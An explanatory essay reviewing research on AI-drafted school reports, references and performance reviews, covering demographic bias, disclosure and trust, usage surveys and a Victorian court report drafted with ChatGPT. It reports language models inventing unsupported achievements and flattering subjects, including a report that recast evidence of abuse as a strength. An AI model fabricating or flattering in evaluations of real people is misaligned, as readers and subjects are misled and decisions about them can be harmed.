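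Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, found something closer to the reverse. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models for feedback on 600 essays by American eighth-graders, adding one sentence about the pupil to the prompt. Feedback for girls contained more suggestions with "consider" and "may", and more use of "love" and "empathy". Feedback for boys contained more suggestions with "try" and more about evidence. Both studies found that a pupil's stated sex can alter the feedback, but they differ on whether girls get more orders.

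Labels other than sex had much larger effects. Tan and colleagues found the 20 words that best distinguished the feedback for each label, then measured what share of the feedback those words made up, with and without the label.

| Label added to the prompt | Share of feedback without the label | Share with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% |
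| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Below academic standards | 10.6% | 13.0% |

The method exaggerates the increases somewhat, because the researchers chose the 20 words from the same feedback in which they counted them. Still, for the same essays, models gave supposed English learners more advice on spelling and verb tenses and less on argument and evidence. They called Black pupils' writing "powerful" and told an Asian pupil to capitalise "I" as a sign of self-respect. Pupils with most of these labels got more praise and less criticism, much as White American teachers had praised a weak essay more when they thought its writer was Latino.

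Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than labels, so removing the pupil's name solves only part of the problem for a teacher who drafts reports with AI. If the note on Ella said "unmotivated" or "learning English", that phrase would probably change her comment more than her name does. Sometimes it should, because a pupil who is learning English may well need help with verb tenses, but the teacher should decide that from the pupil's work.

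The user's writing style may also matter. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that phrasing associated with women or men influenced models' answers more than explicit markers such as names. Most name-swap tests hold the style of the request constant, so they can't detect this effect. Two teachers who enter the same facts about a pupil might get different drafts because one writes "Could we put together a comment?" and the other writes "Write a comment."

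### When the model has a full record

With a longer record, a model has less need to invent details, but some details must be left out. Rickman (2025) studied this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people from a London council's real records. Rickman made a male and a female version of each description, checked that they matched sentence by sentence, and had four models summarise both at six lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries.

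Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences by sex on any measure, but Google's Gemma, released the same year, showed many. Gemma's summaries of men's records contained about 5% more terms for physical health and 8% more for mental health than its summaries of women's records. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries written from identical records, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

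Such a difference could affect the care someone gets, since councils allocate services by need. Whether a description helps its subject depends on the decision the reader has to make, and here the men's more negative summaries could help them because the reader was looking for evidence of need. The usual worry is the reverse, that models will flatter men.

Rickman also checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for men or left them out for women. A search of every summary for 54 medical terms found only 18 cases in which a term was missing from the original record, 11 about women and seven about men. This is one of the few direct counts of invented facts in texts about real people. Rickman gives the rate as 18 in about 1.6 million opportunities (54 terms in each of 29,616 summaries). Counting by summary is more useful, because most records give a model no reason to mention most illnesses.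 Fewer than one summary in 1,600 contained an invented term from the list.

The differences in Gemma's summaries therefore came mainly from omission. But the low count can't be applied to Ella's comment, because Rickman's models were shortening descriptions of at least 200 words, while the chatbot Ella's teacher used had to expand three items into 100 words. The list also covered only medical terms, so it would have missed an invented remark about someone's mood or steady improvement.

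*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of written evaluations, with almost a million summaries of made-up résumés. Four models summarised each résumé under eight names, which suggested different combinations of sex and ethnicity. Each summary had to contain three sentences reporting facts from the résumé and a fourth explaining how well the applicant suited a job.

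The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, and the résumés supported most of them, according to an automatic check. The evaluative sentence was usually stable too, but it occasionally changed a lot, especially in the three open models. GPT-4o-mini's output varied about as much as it did when Nghiem and colleagues ran the same request twice.

Most of these large changes had little to do with the name. In 72% to 88% of the cases in which a new name changed the evaluation sharply, rerunning the request with the *same* name also changed it sharply. No group consistently received better evaluations, so these results suggest inconsistency more than prejudice.

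This variation may still lead to an applicant losing a job. Nghiem and colleagues had other models score the applicants' suitability out of ten. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the evaluative sentences, its scores for identical résumés differed by two points or more in 14% of cases. The figure was 6% when it saw all four sentences, including the factual ones, and 5% when it read the résumés themselves, so keeping the facts beside the judgement removed most of the instability. The study also suggests a simple check for evaluators, who could generate a draft twice from the same notes to find many of the judgements that are liable to change, then settle them from the evidence.

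The prompts in this experiment told the models to call every applicant "they" and not to add unsupported qualifications. A manager who types a quick request into a chatbot gives no such instructions, so ordinary drafts could be less stable than these.

### Performance reviews

No name-swap test of AI-written performance reviews seems to have appeared in 2026. The nearest study, *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), examined model-written evaluations of university teachers, a use it described as largely unexplored.

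Researchers have studied models' scores and hiring choices much more, and these often favour women. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generally favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes another set of experiments, in which models rated women and people of colour above White men with the same qualifications. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026) reports that most models chose women for promotion slightly more often than men with identical profiles. Removing the gender field reduced the gap but did not close it, probably because the names remained.

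Not every test finds an effect. *Invisible Filters* (2025) changed the names on transcripts of Indian job interviews to suggest a different sex, region or caste. Region and caste had no significant effect on the scores any of the four models gave. Sex had a small effect on two measures, but this effect disappeared in more detailed comparisons.

A model could give a woman a slightly higher rating and still describe her in warmer, less agentic terms. Researchers therefore can't tell from scores alone whether AI-written reviews contain stereotyped language, or from wording alone who will be promoted. A useful test for employers would be to have the model write both a review and a rating, then ask managers to rate the employee from the review alone.

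In scoring experiments, better evidence improved models' judgement, and it should also help human managers who write reviews. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, found that models reproduced the familiar rating patterns of human evaluators when they rated people one at a time without clear standards. The models were more accurate when they assessed several people together. Given objective but imperfect measures of performance, they were substantially more accurate than human raters, partly because concern for the employee influenced them less.

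### Is there less bias in newer models?

The gender gap in ChatGPT's reference letters may have narrowed. Its 2023 letters used noticeably more agentic language for men than for women, and its 2025 letters showed no such gap. But the two studies used different prompts, subjects and measures, and the 2025 study was too small to reliably detect a gap the size of the earlier one. Kaplan and colleagues had already shown that changing a few words in the request could remove or reverse the gap within a single version of ChatGPT.

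Release date is a poor guide to which company's model will show less gender bias. In the care-record study, Gemma showed more differences by sex than two models from 2019, while Llama 3, released around the same time as Gemma, showed none. Llama 3's result may not apply to other tasks, since Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in its summaries of Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, still changed their feedback when the gendered words in an essay changed.

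The obvious way to settle the question is to repeat one experiment on each new model. Kaplan and colleagues published all their prompts and letters and recommended their method for this purpose, so anyone could send the same six requests for the same 200 names to a current chatbot. Until someone does, it is reasonable to think that crude contrasts between men and women have become less common in the leading chatbots' letters, but not that they have disappeared. The evidence on ethnicity and disability is too thin to show a trend either way.

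### Why bias gets more attention than fabrication

A name-swap test compares letters that differ only in the name the model was given, so the experimenter doesn't need to know anything about the pupils. To find a fabrication, someone has to check each statement against the evaluator's evidence, much of which may exist only in the evaluator's memory. The research on human letters had also produced word lists that a computer could apply to thousands of AI-written letters in minutes. No comparable tool separates an invented fact from a fair inference or an honest opinion, as the trouble with the entailment test shows.

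Kaplan and colleagues' requests contained only a name and the purpose of the letter, yet the model wrote in one letter that Nicholas's work had led to "groundbreaking discoveries". It invented any factual detail that letter gave about his career. The researchers compared the wording of letters for men and women but didn't count the inventions, although these letters could provide some of the material for a count. Medical researchers have occasionally studied invention and bias together. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of earlier studies, describes one in which GPT-3.5-turbo's medical reports contained fabricated patient histories and showed racial bias.

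The emphasis on bias can make a model look safer than it is. A chatbot that called every pupil "always kind and supportive", or credited every pupil with accurate results in chemistry, would pass a name-swap test. Training a model to treat names alike could remove the stereotypes from its guesses without reducing the number of guesses.

To measure both, researchers could write short notes on imaginary pupils, generate comments for each note under different names, and have people mark every statement as supported, reasonably inferred or unsupported. They could then see how the number of unsupported statements changes as the notes get longer, and whether it differs between girls and boys. The marking would take a lot of work. Fifty notes, each with two names and ten drafts per name, would produce 1,000 comments, and if each contained about as many statements as Ella's, the markers would have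 to judge about 11,000 statements.

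## Experiments on the people who edit and read the drafts

An invented detail does no harm if the evaluator deletes it, and less harm if the reader recognises it as a guess. Experiments suggest that evaluators often leave such details in and that readers often don't recognise them as guesses, although most of the evidence comes from tasks that only resemble editing or reading a school report.

### Do evaluators correct what they are given?

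The closest test of editing comes from medicine. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Joshua Biro and colleagues gave 20 doctors AI-drafted replies to simulated patient messages and asked them to edit the replies before sending them. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and the 20 doctors together sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unchanged.

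Those doctors could use their medical training to spot a mistake, but Ella's science teacher can check the sentence about her practical work only against memory, which a plausible sentence may alter. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found a similar effect on opinions in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). About 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The posts written with the assistant leaned towards that side, and so did their writers' answers to a survey afterwards. A teacher who reads that Ella's confidence "has grown steadily" may come to believe it, though nobody seems to have tested this with beliefs about pupils.

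Evaluators may also correct some mistakes more readily than others. Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm that scored the employee's customer relationships. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes the results, which appeared in *The Accounting Review*. About 60% of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42% did when it recommended a low one. Managers who avoided the low rating tended to worry about their relationship with the employee rather than technical flaws in the algorithm.

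Some managers could adjust the final score slightly, but this made them no more likely to use a low one. Others could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback, and 63% of them used the low rating, so the gap disappeared. According to UNSW Business School, changing the weights made managers feel they understood the calculation.

The experiment measured whether managers accepted a score, not whether the score was right, and it did not test drafted text. If managers treat text the same way, they will question invented criticism and let invented praise stand. Their edits would then do little to correct drafts like Ella's, in which most of the unsupported details are flattering. Rewording a finished draft resembles nudging the score, while choosing which records the tool should draw on is closer to changing the weights. Giving managers that choice might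 make them more willing to keep a criticism that the records support.

Medical school staff who draft references with AI say that they edit carefully. *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, describes how two of them work. Lisa Daniels Torrisi of Emory University writes bullet points about each student and has Microsoft Copilot turn them into paragraphs. Ronald Rodriguez, a urology professor in San Antonio, tells the AI whatever comes to mind about a student, gets an organised draft in about 30 seconds, asks for several revisions and edits the last one.

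Both professors put their own observations in first, which gives them something to check the draft against. But they are describing their own habits, and nobody counted what they missed. An experimenter could add unsupported sentences to drafts about pupils, give the drafts to teachers who know those pupils, and count how many of the sentences the teachers leave in. No such study seems to exist for school reports, references or performance reviews.

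### Can readers tell?

*Brain versus bot* (Preiksaitis, Nash and colleagues, 2023) tested whether academic doctors could recognise AI-written references. The letters supported four real candidates for promotion to associate professor. Two people who had together written more than 100 such letters wrote one for each candidate. Two junior colleagues who had never written one produced theirs with ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The juniors could ask ChatGPT for changes but couldn't add words of their own. Each of 32 doctors read eight of the resulting 16 letters.

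The doctors identified the author correctly 59.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was no higher when they felt certain or took longer to decide, and those who had read more than 100 references in their careers did no better than the rest. The published margin of error is less than one percentage point, apparently because the researchers calculated it from responses simulated by their statistical model. An ordinary calculation from 256 judgements gives a range of about 53% to 65%, so even at the top of the range readers would be wrong about a third of the time.

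In a study by Preiksaitis and colleagues, doctors rated the quality of letters at an average of 2.49 out of 5 when they *believed* a person had written them, and 1.72 when they believed AI had. When the letters were grouped by who had actually written them, the averages were 2.21 for people and 2.08 for AI, which isn't a significant difference. The doctors may have marked letters down for seeming artificial, or they may have disliked a letter first and then decided that AI wrote it. Either way, a referee who writes a stiff letter without AI could have it marked down.

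An average accuracy can hide large differences between readers. In *Should my recommendation letter be written by artificial intelligence?*, Mansour, Burman and colleagues (2024) showed three directors of orthopaedic training programmes staff-written letters for 13 applicants and AI versions of those letters. The directors recognised 15%, 77% and 92% of the AI letters. The average, 61%, is close to the result in *Brain versus bot*, but none of the three directors scored close to it. The figures also cover only the AI letters, so a director who labelled every letter as AI-written would have scored 100%.

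Practice may help more with some kinds of text. In *Comparison of Internal Medicine Residency Application Personal Statements*, reviewers told GPT-4's statements from real ones 75% of the time, and their accuracy rose by about 3.2% for every ten statements they read. But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions with only 50–52% accuracy. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%, but people who write with language models every day did much better. A parent who uses a chatbot daily might therefore recognise Ella's comment as AI-written more easily than a headteacher who has read thousands of reports but never used a chatbot.

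Many evaluators write a draft themselves and ask AI to improve it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that readers were close to chance at recognising posts that AI had altered like this, however much it had changed them. Readers flagged 44.6% of the posts when the model had been told not to sound like AI, compared with 38.7% when it had simply been asked to refine the text. These readers knew they were looking for AI. Parents reading a school report would probably notice less, because nothing prompts them to look for it.

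The most realistic recent evidence concerns essays that applicants write about themselves. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at an American public policy school to judge up to 100 real essays each. GPTZero, a commercial detector, had classified half of the essays as probably AI-written. In random pairs of one AI essay and one human essay, the officers had rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time.

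About 68% of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written had come from AI, but this figure depends on the even mix of AI and human essays. The published results imply that the officers suspected roughly 72% of the AI essays and 34% of the human ones. If only one essay in ten came from AI, about four in five of the essays they suspected would have been written by honest applicants.

The officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the writing and for whether AI had really written it. Actual AI authorship made no significant difference after the same adjustments. Among the doctors in *Brain versus bot*, too, suspicion hurt the writer more than AI use itself did.

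The school had banned AI, yet 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that was mainly AI-written. AI greatly improved the essays' grammar, style and clarity, but improved their substance only slightly. In the two previous years, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower, or about 3.5 points lower for a typical AI user, after adjustment for several hundred other characteristics. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain part of this. A committee may also judge a busy referee who uses AI less harshly than an applicant who has broken a rule.

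Better detection of AI-written text would solve only part of the problem. Ella's parents could know that a chatbot drafted her comment without knowing whether anyone had watched her practical work. None of these experiments asked readers to pick out statements that lacked evidence.

### When every candidate gets a good letter

Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, compared letters for seven students whom West Virginia University had chosen to interview for family medicine training. Each student had two real references. The researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 to write a third in the role of a doctor, using the qualifications that the student had emphasised in their personal statement. Eight faculty members then rated the quality of all 21 letters from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), without knowing that AI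 had written any of them.

ChatGPT's letters averaged 4.14 and the human letters 3.29. Snedegar and colleagues also divided the students into stronger and weaker candidates, using scores the programme had recorded before the interviews.

| Average rating | Stronger candidates | Weaker candidates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human letters | 3.63 | 2.85 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT letters | 4.13 | 4.17 | −0.04 |

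The ratings of the human letters would have helped a reader guess which candidates were stronger, but the ratings of ChatGPT's letters would have been no help. This fits the data-processing inequality, because ChatGPT never received the referees' opinions and worked only from each student's account of their own merits. Weak and strong candidates alike describe themselves flatteringly, and ChatGPT wrote up every account in the same polished style.

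The result therefore applies best to a referee who gives a chatbot the applicant's own statement and signs the letter it writes. A referee who dictates six months of observations, as Rodriguez does, gives the model much more material for distinguishing one student from another. The ChatGPT letters may also have listed different achievements that a committee could have compared, so their equal ratings don't prove that they were interchangeable.

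The sample is tiny. The published averages imply four stronger candidates and three weaker ones, so a one-point drop in one letter's score would have cut the weaker group's average by a third of a point. Snedegar and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT's letters scored higher than the human ones within each group, but reported no test of whether the two differences in the last column differed from each other.

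The raters also judged the letter rather than the candidate, and each used their own idea of quality. Training programmes choose what goes into the pre-interview scores. If this one included the original references, the human letters would match the scores partly for that reason. ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and a current model would probably write more varied letters.

Other experiments had mixed results on whether AI letters are better. The directors in the orthopaedic study preferred the staff-written version for 62% to 69% of applicants. But Snedegar told the AAMC that he had tried to show that AI couldn't improve on his own letters and had "failed miserably", because the AI letters flowed better and looked more professional.

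*Labor market signals* (2026) describes a similar loss of information in hiring, concluding that AI makes cover letters less informative. In its two field experiments, AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants. This didn't win them more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

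### Why the subject's approval proves little

A manager might ask the employee whether a draft seems right. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer showed why this is a weak check. Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handed each of them a sketch supposedly based on their answers. On average they rated its accuracy at 4.26 out of 5, although they had all received the same 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book. One was "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you."

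Psychologists call this the *Barnum effect*, the tendency to accept a general description as an accurate account of oneself in particular. D. H. Dickson and I. W. Kelly's review of later studies, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (1985), found that people accept such descriptions more readily when the wording is favourable and when they believe the descriptions were written specifically for them. A report comment with the pupil's name in it usually meets both conditions.

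Much of Ella's comment would fit half of Year 8. If she reads that she "can be reluctant to speak in front of the class" and agrees, she has confirmed something true of most thirteen-year-olds. A school could learn more by removing the names from five quiet pupils' comments and asking each pupil to find their own. If they succeed only about one time in five, as they would by guessing, the comments contain nothing the pupils recognise as theirs.

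Forer's statements were about personality, where it is hard to be plainly wrong, but a report can be plainly wrong about a specific event. If Ella lost her table of results, she may well notice that her report praises her for accurate recording. Her objection would be good evidence that the sentence is wrong, but her silence would be weaker evidence that it is right, because few people dispute praise. A teacher who reads the draft and thinks "yes, that's Ella" may be making the same mistake as Forer's students, though Forer tested only people's judgements of themselves.

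### What disclosure does to trust

Disclosing AI use would save readers from guessing, but it can reduce their trust in the evaluator. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 people. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, didn't prevent a loss of trust, and people who often used AI themselves reacted the same way. Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use.

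This gives evaluators a reason to keep quiet about using AI. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in a referee by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 32 (the second figure is invented). Keeping quiet then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below 50%, and most readers are poor at recognising AI writing. This does not settle whether the law or professional rules should require disclosure.

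In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann tried to explain why people lose trust in someone who discloses AI use. Participants who read an invented scenario involving such a disclosure saw the person's way of working as less typical, the person as less committed to the job, and the work as less authentic. These impressions lowered their trust. Working this way should seem more typical as AI drafting becomes normal, but parents might still conclude that a teacher couldn't be bothered to write about their child. The participants were also judging strangers, while many parents have met the teacher.

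Studies of managers' emails found a similar effect. University of Florida's *Should you use AI to write work emails?* describes an experiment by Anthony Coman and Peter Cardon in which professionals at first viewed AI-written congratulations, corrections and apologies positively, but found most of the messages less sincere and caring once the researchers told them about the AI. Coman and Cardon later surveyed about 1,100 professionals, according to University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*. CORDIS's *Should AI write your work emails?* reports that only 40% to 52% thought a supervisor who relied heavily on AI for a congratulatory message was sincere, compared with 83% for one who used it lightly.

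People congratulate someone mainly to express a feeling, so these results may exaggerate the damage to a performance review, which is supposed to report facts. They probably apply better to a reference, because a referee also personally endorses the applicant.

The amount and kind of disclosure may matter too. Readers in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) commented more harshly as the disclosed share of AI writing rose. But *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news articles, found that not every disclosure reduced trust and that about two-thirds of participants preferred a detailed one. None of these studies seems to have tested the effect of disclosing what the writer's judgments are based on. Parents might react differently to "AI helped me word this" if the teacher added, "I have taught Ella for three hours a week since September."

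Disclosure can also change how well people use the feedback. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 265 new employees who collected overdue loans by phone for a large Asian finance company. For a month, each employee received daily emails that pointed out mistakes in their recorded calls and suggested better wording. The company randomly chose whether an AI system or a manager produced the feedback and, separately, which of the two it named as the source, so half of the employees were misinformed about the source.

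The table shows the average amount each group collected per day, in local currency. Each figure is the group's average for the month before plus its published gain.

| Real source of the feedback | Company named AI | Company named a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Overall, employees collected 12.9% more when their feedback came from AI and 5.4% less when they believed it did. The loss appeared even when a manager had written the feedback, so the quality of the feedback can't explain it. In a survey, employees who thought the feedback came from AI trusted it less and worried more that AI would replace them. The group that did best received AI feedback that was falsely labelled as human, an uncomfortable result for anyone who wants firms to be open about using AI.

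Tong and colleagues found a smaller loss among employees who had been at the company longer, and suggest that firms give AI feedback to veterans and human feedback to newcomers. But nobody in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months, so the experiment is weak evidence about veterans. The AI system also predates today's chatbots and worked from recordings, with an error rate below 1% in the company's pilot. It found about 24 mistakes per email, compared with 11 for the managers, from the same number of calls. A manager who gives a chatbot three words about an employee has no reason to expect a similar benefit.

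## Surveys of use and documented errors

In recent surveys, roughly three in ten teachers had used AI for references or school reports. The figures for managers are less reliable. Surveys can't show how many false statements reach readers, because evaluators can't report mistakes they never noticed. The best evidence on errors comes from individual cases, above all a court report that a child protection worker in Australia drafted with ChatGPT in 2023.

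### Recommendation letters

In February and March 2024, foundry10, an education research organisation in Seattle, surveyed 425 American high-school teachers. *31% of Teachers Used ChatGPT for College Rec Letters* (Thacker, 2026) reports that 31% of them had used a generative AI tool to help write at least one college recommendation letter. If the teachers were a random sample, the true figure would probably lie between about 27% and 35%. The wording adds more uncertainty than the sampling, because a teacher who asked the tool for a better opening sentence counts the same as one who signed a letter it had drafted in full.

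Klein (2024), in *Teachers Use This High Tech Hack to Knock Out Recommendation Letters*, reports that 130 of the 425 teachers had used AI for their letters and 267 hadn't. The other 28 may write no letters or may have skipped the question. Excluding them raises the share who had used AI from 31% to 33%.

About half of the 130 users wanted to make the task less stressful, and about a third thought AI improved their letters. Among the non-users, about half worried that their letters would lack a personal touch, and a little over 40% had doubts about passing off AI's work as their own. None of the reasons Klein reports is about the risk of a letter saying something untrue about the student.

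Nearly 40% of teachers who answered an *Education Week* poll on LinkedIn in 2022 wrote more than ten recommendation letters a year, and 10% wrote more than 30. Some teachers estimate that each letter takes an hour or longer.

Teachers rated AI-assisted references as more ethical than AI-assisted application essays, at 3.26 out of 5 compared with 2.91. The 523 teenagers in the same study rated both at 2.91. Jennifer Rubin, who led the research, told Klein that teachers justified the difference by saying that pupils are still learning to write and need to show colleges that they can, whereas teachers already write well and are simply doing part of their job. But colleges ask for references to learn what the teacher has seen of the applicant, and a skilled writer can sign an unsupported sentence as easily as anyone else.

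The foundry10 figure is old, and Riddhi Divanji, one of the researchers, acknowledged in EdSurge's *Are High School Counselors Encouraging AI for College Applications?* (2025) that the share had most likely risen. The National Education Union's *State of education* survey from February 2026 found that general use of AI among its teacher members in England rose from 53% to 76% in a year.

### School reports

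The Education Review Office (ERO), the New Zealand government agency that evaluates schools, surveyed 859 teachers in the first school term of 2026. According to ERO's *Ready or not* (2026), 31% used AI for reporting to parents. In England, the polling app Teacher Tapp asked between 8,000 and 10,000 teachers about AI in November and December 2025. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports that 39% of those who had used AI for schoolwork used it for school reports. YouGov polled 1,033 UK teachers for Bett, an education technology show, and also found that 39% of AI users used it for school reports, according to Kenney's *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*. Bett Brasil gives the survey dates as 16 to 29 June 2026.

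The last column of the table multiplies each figure by the share of teachers who use AI at all.

| Survey | Teachers | AI users who use it for reports | Rough share of all teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERO, early 2026 | 859 in New Zealand | 31% | 26% |
| Teacher Tapp, late 2025 | 8,000–10,000 in England | 39% | 34% |
| YouGov, June 2026 | 1,033 in the UK | 39% | 31% |

ERO's 31% appears to cover only teachers who use AI, as do its figures for lesson planning and resources. If it covers all teachers, the figure in the last column should also be 31%.

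Primary teachers use AI for reports more than secondary teachers do. In New Zealand the figures are 36% and 26%, and in England 55% of primary teachers who use AI use it for reports. ERO notes that primary teachers report on more parts of a child's learning. They also usually spend most of the day with one class, while a secondary teacher may have a hundred comments to write and know less about each pupil. The teachers most likely to use AI for reports are therefore probably the ones who know their pupils best.

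The share of reports that AI drafts could be much lower than the share of teachers who have tried it. More than half of teachers in England who used AI had used it to plan lessons, but only 14% of all teachers had used it for their most recent lesson, nearly all of them only in part. The gap may be smaller for reports, since a teacher who uses AI for one pupil's report will probably use it for the whole class.

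Teachers told ERO that they used AI to write first drafts, adjust the tone and make feedback clearer or more constructive. Secondary school leaders described using it for testimonials, a type of reference, for scholarship applications. In the YouGov poll, 13% of AI users had used it for contributions on special educational needs, including education, health and care plans. An error in these contributions could affect the help a child receives.

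Some teachers avoid AI altogether. In England, 56% of non-users doubted its reliability, 35% thought it wouldn't save time because they would have to check the results, and 24% were concerned about data protection. Only 19% weren't confident they could learn to use it. Non-users in New Zealand gave similar reasons, and a small group called themselves "conscientious objectors". These answers are about AI in general, so they don't show why a teacher who uses it for quizzes might refuse to use it for reports.

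Many New Zealand parents were comfortable with AI-assisted reports as long as the teacher reviewed them carefully. Some worried that they couldn't tell when a teacher had used AI or whether the feedback was authentic.

### Performance reviews

ResumeBuilder, a careers website, commissioned a survey of 1,342 American managers in 2025. About 60% relied on AI for decisions about their direct reports, including pay, promotion and dismissal, according to Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025). One in five said they often or always let AI decide without human input.

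NewsNation's *Managers are using AI to determine raises, promotions, layoffs* notes that the survey doesn't detail how managers used AI, and that organising figures for a review is very different from asking ChatGPT whom to fire. Figures on the use of AI in decisions also don't show how many managers use it to draft the review itself.

Two other surveys are closer to the subject but also have weaknesses. In HubSpot's *AI Performance Review Playbook*, 35% of respondents had used AI in their review process. Respondents included ordinary employees as well as managers, so some were probably writing about themselves. For 40% of respondents, the biggest struggle was writing feedback that is "specific and observable". AI can easily make feedback sound specific, but it can't observe the employee, so managers who want help with this problem are at high risk of false specificity.

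Tech Edt's *Managers increasingly turn to AI for performance reviews* (2025) reports that ZeroBounce, an email-services company, surveyed 1,000 American professionals. TechRadar's *Huge numbers of managers admit to using AI* reports that 26% of employees suspected that AI had generated their review. Readers in experiments were often little better than chance at recognising AI writing, so this figure is better evidence of distrust than of use.

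### What schools and employers allow

Teacher Tapp's *Can you use AI to write reports?*, an undated summary from a summer report season, covers primary schools in England. Over half of the teachers said their school had no policy on using AI to write reports. A third said their school allowed AI, but only 13% knew of any rules for using it, and 5% said their school had banned it. Headteachers were more likely than classroom teachers to say that their school allowed AI under specific rules (27% compared with 11%), so some teachers may be breaking their school's rules without knowing it.

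Many schools also lack a general AI policy. In the YouGov poll, 48% of teachers said their school had no written policy, and another 19% didn't know whether it had one. In New Zealand, 28% of school leaders had a policy on how teachers use AI for teaching, and 41% were working on one.

In late 2025 JPMorgan Chase let managers use its in-house chatbot to help write performance reviews but forbade them to use AI to assign scores or decide pay or promotion, according to Carrier Management (2025). In its guidelines, the bank says AI is "not a substitute for human judgment". It describes the draft as a "starting point" and holds employees responsible for whatever they submit, according to Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews*.

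Having the manager choose the score without the chatbot protects the part of the review that most directly affects pay, and keeps the score from depending on how fluently the chatbot writes. However, people who decide on promotions may also read the words, and an invented achievement can sway them. A manager could also read a flattering draft and then pick a score to match it. Choosing the score before asking for a draft would prevent this, but the chatbot might then invent reasons for the score.

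Some firms give software a larger role. The payroll company Rippling sells a system that examines new employees' first 90 days of work, such as code or replies to customers, and labels each person "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention". Managers respond with a thumbs up or down. Unlike a chatbot given only a three-word note, the system has evidence of the employee's work, but it makes the kind of judgement that JPMorgan reserves for people.

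Managers have reasonable arguments for using AI. In Carrier Management's article, Benjamin Levick, who leads AI at the corporate card company Ramp, argued that without it, a manager with a few hours might read 2% of someone's work and base the whole review on that. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, added that managers forget things and give too much weight to recent events, so AI can often be more objective. But he said employees may dismiss praise if they doubt that it came from their boss. Chatbots also tend to flatter, so a draft may gloss over poor performance.

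### A court report in Victoria

When child protection workers in the Australian state of Victoria ask the Children's Court to protect a child, they write a report on the risks to the child and how well the parents can provide care. The court uses it to decide whether the child needs protection and what kind of order to make. In September 2024, the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), published *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, which describes how one of these reports went wrong.

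The report concerned a young child whose parents faced charges of sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had removed the child from their care under interim orders. Around September 2023, a worker used ChatGPT to draft the report. It recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later presented the same doll as a notable strength because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys" that supported the child's development.

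The worker's manager reviewed and approved the report before it went to court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department read it and noticed strange language and an inadequate risk assessment. The lawyer suspected that ChatGPT had been used and reported the concern. When the department investigated, the worker admitted using ChatGPT. The department arranged with the court to replace the report, and told OVIC and the people affected. The report had understated the danger to the child, but this didn't change any decision about the child.

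The worker used ChatGPT to save time and to make the work look more professional, for instance by expanding bullet points into full paragraphs. Many teachers would give the same reasons. The worker also claimed to have checked and edited the output.

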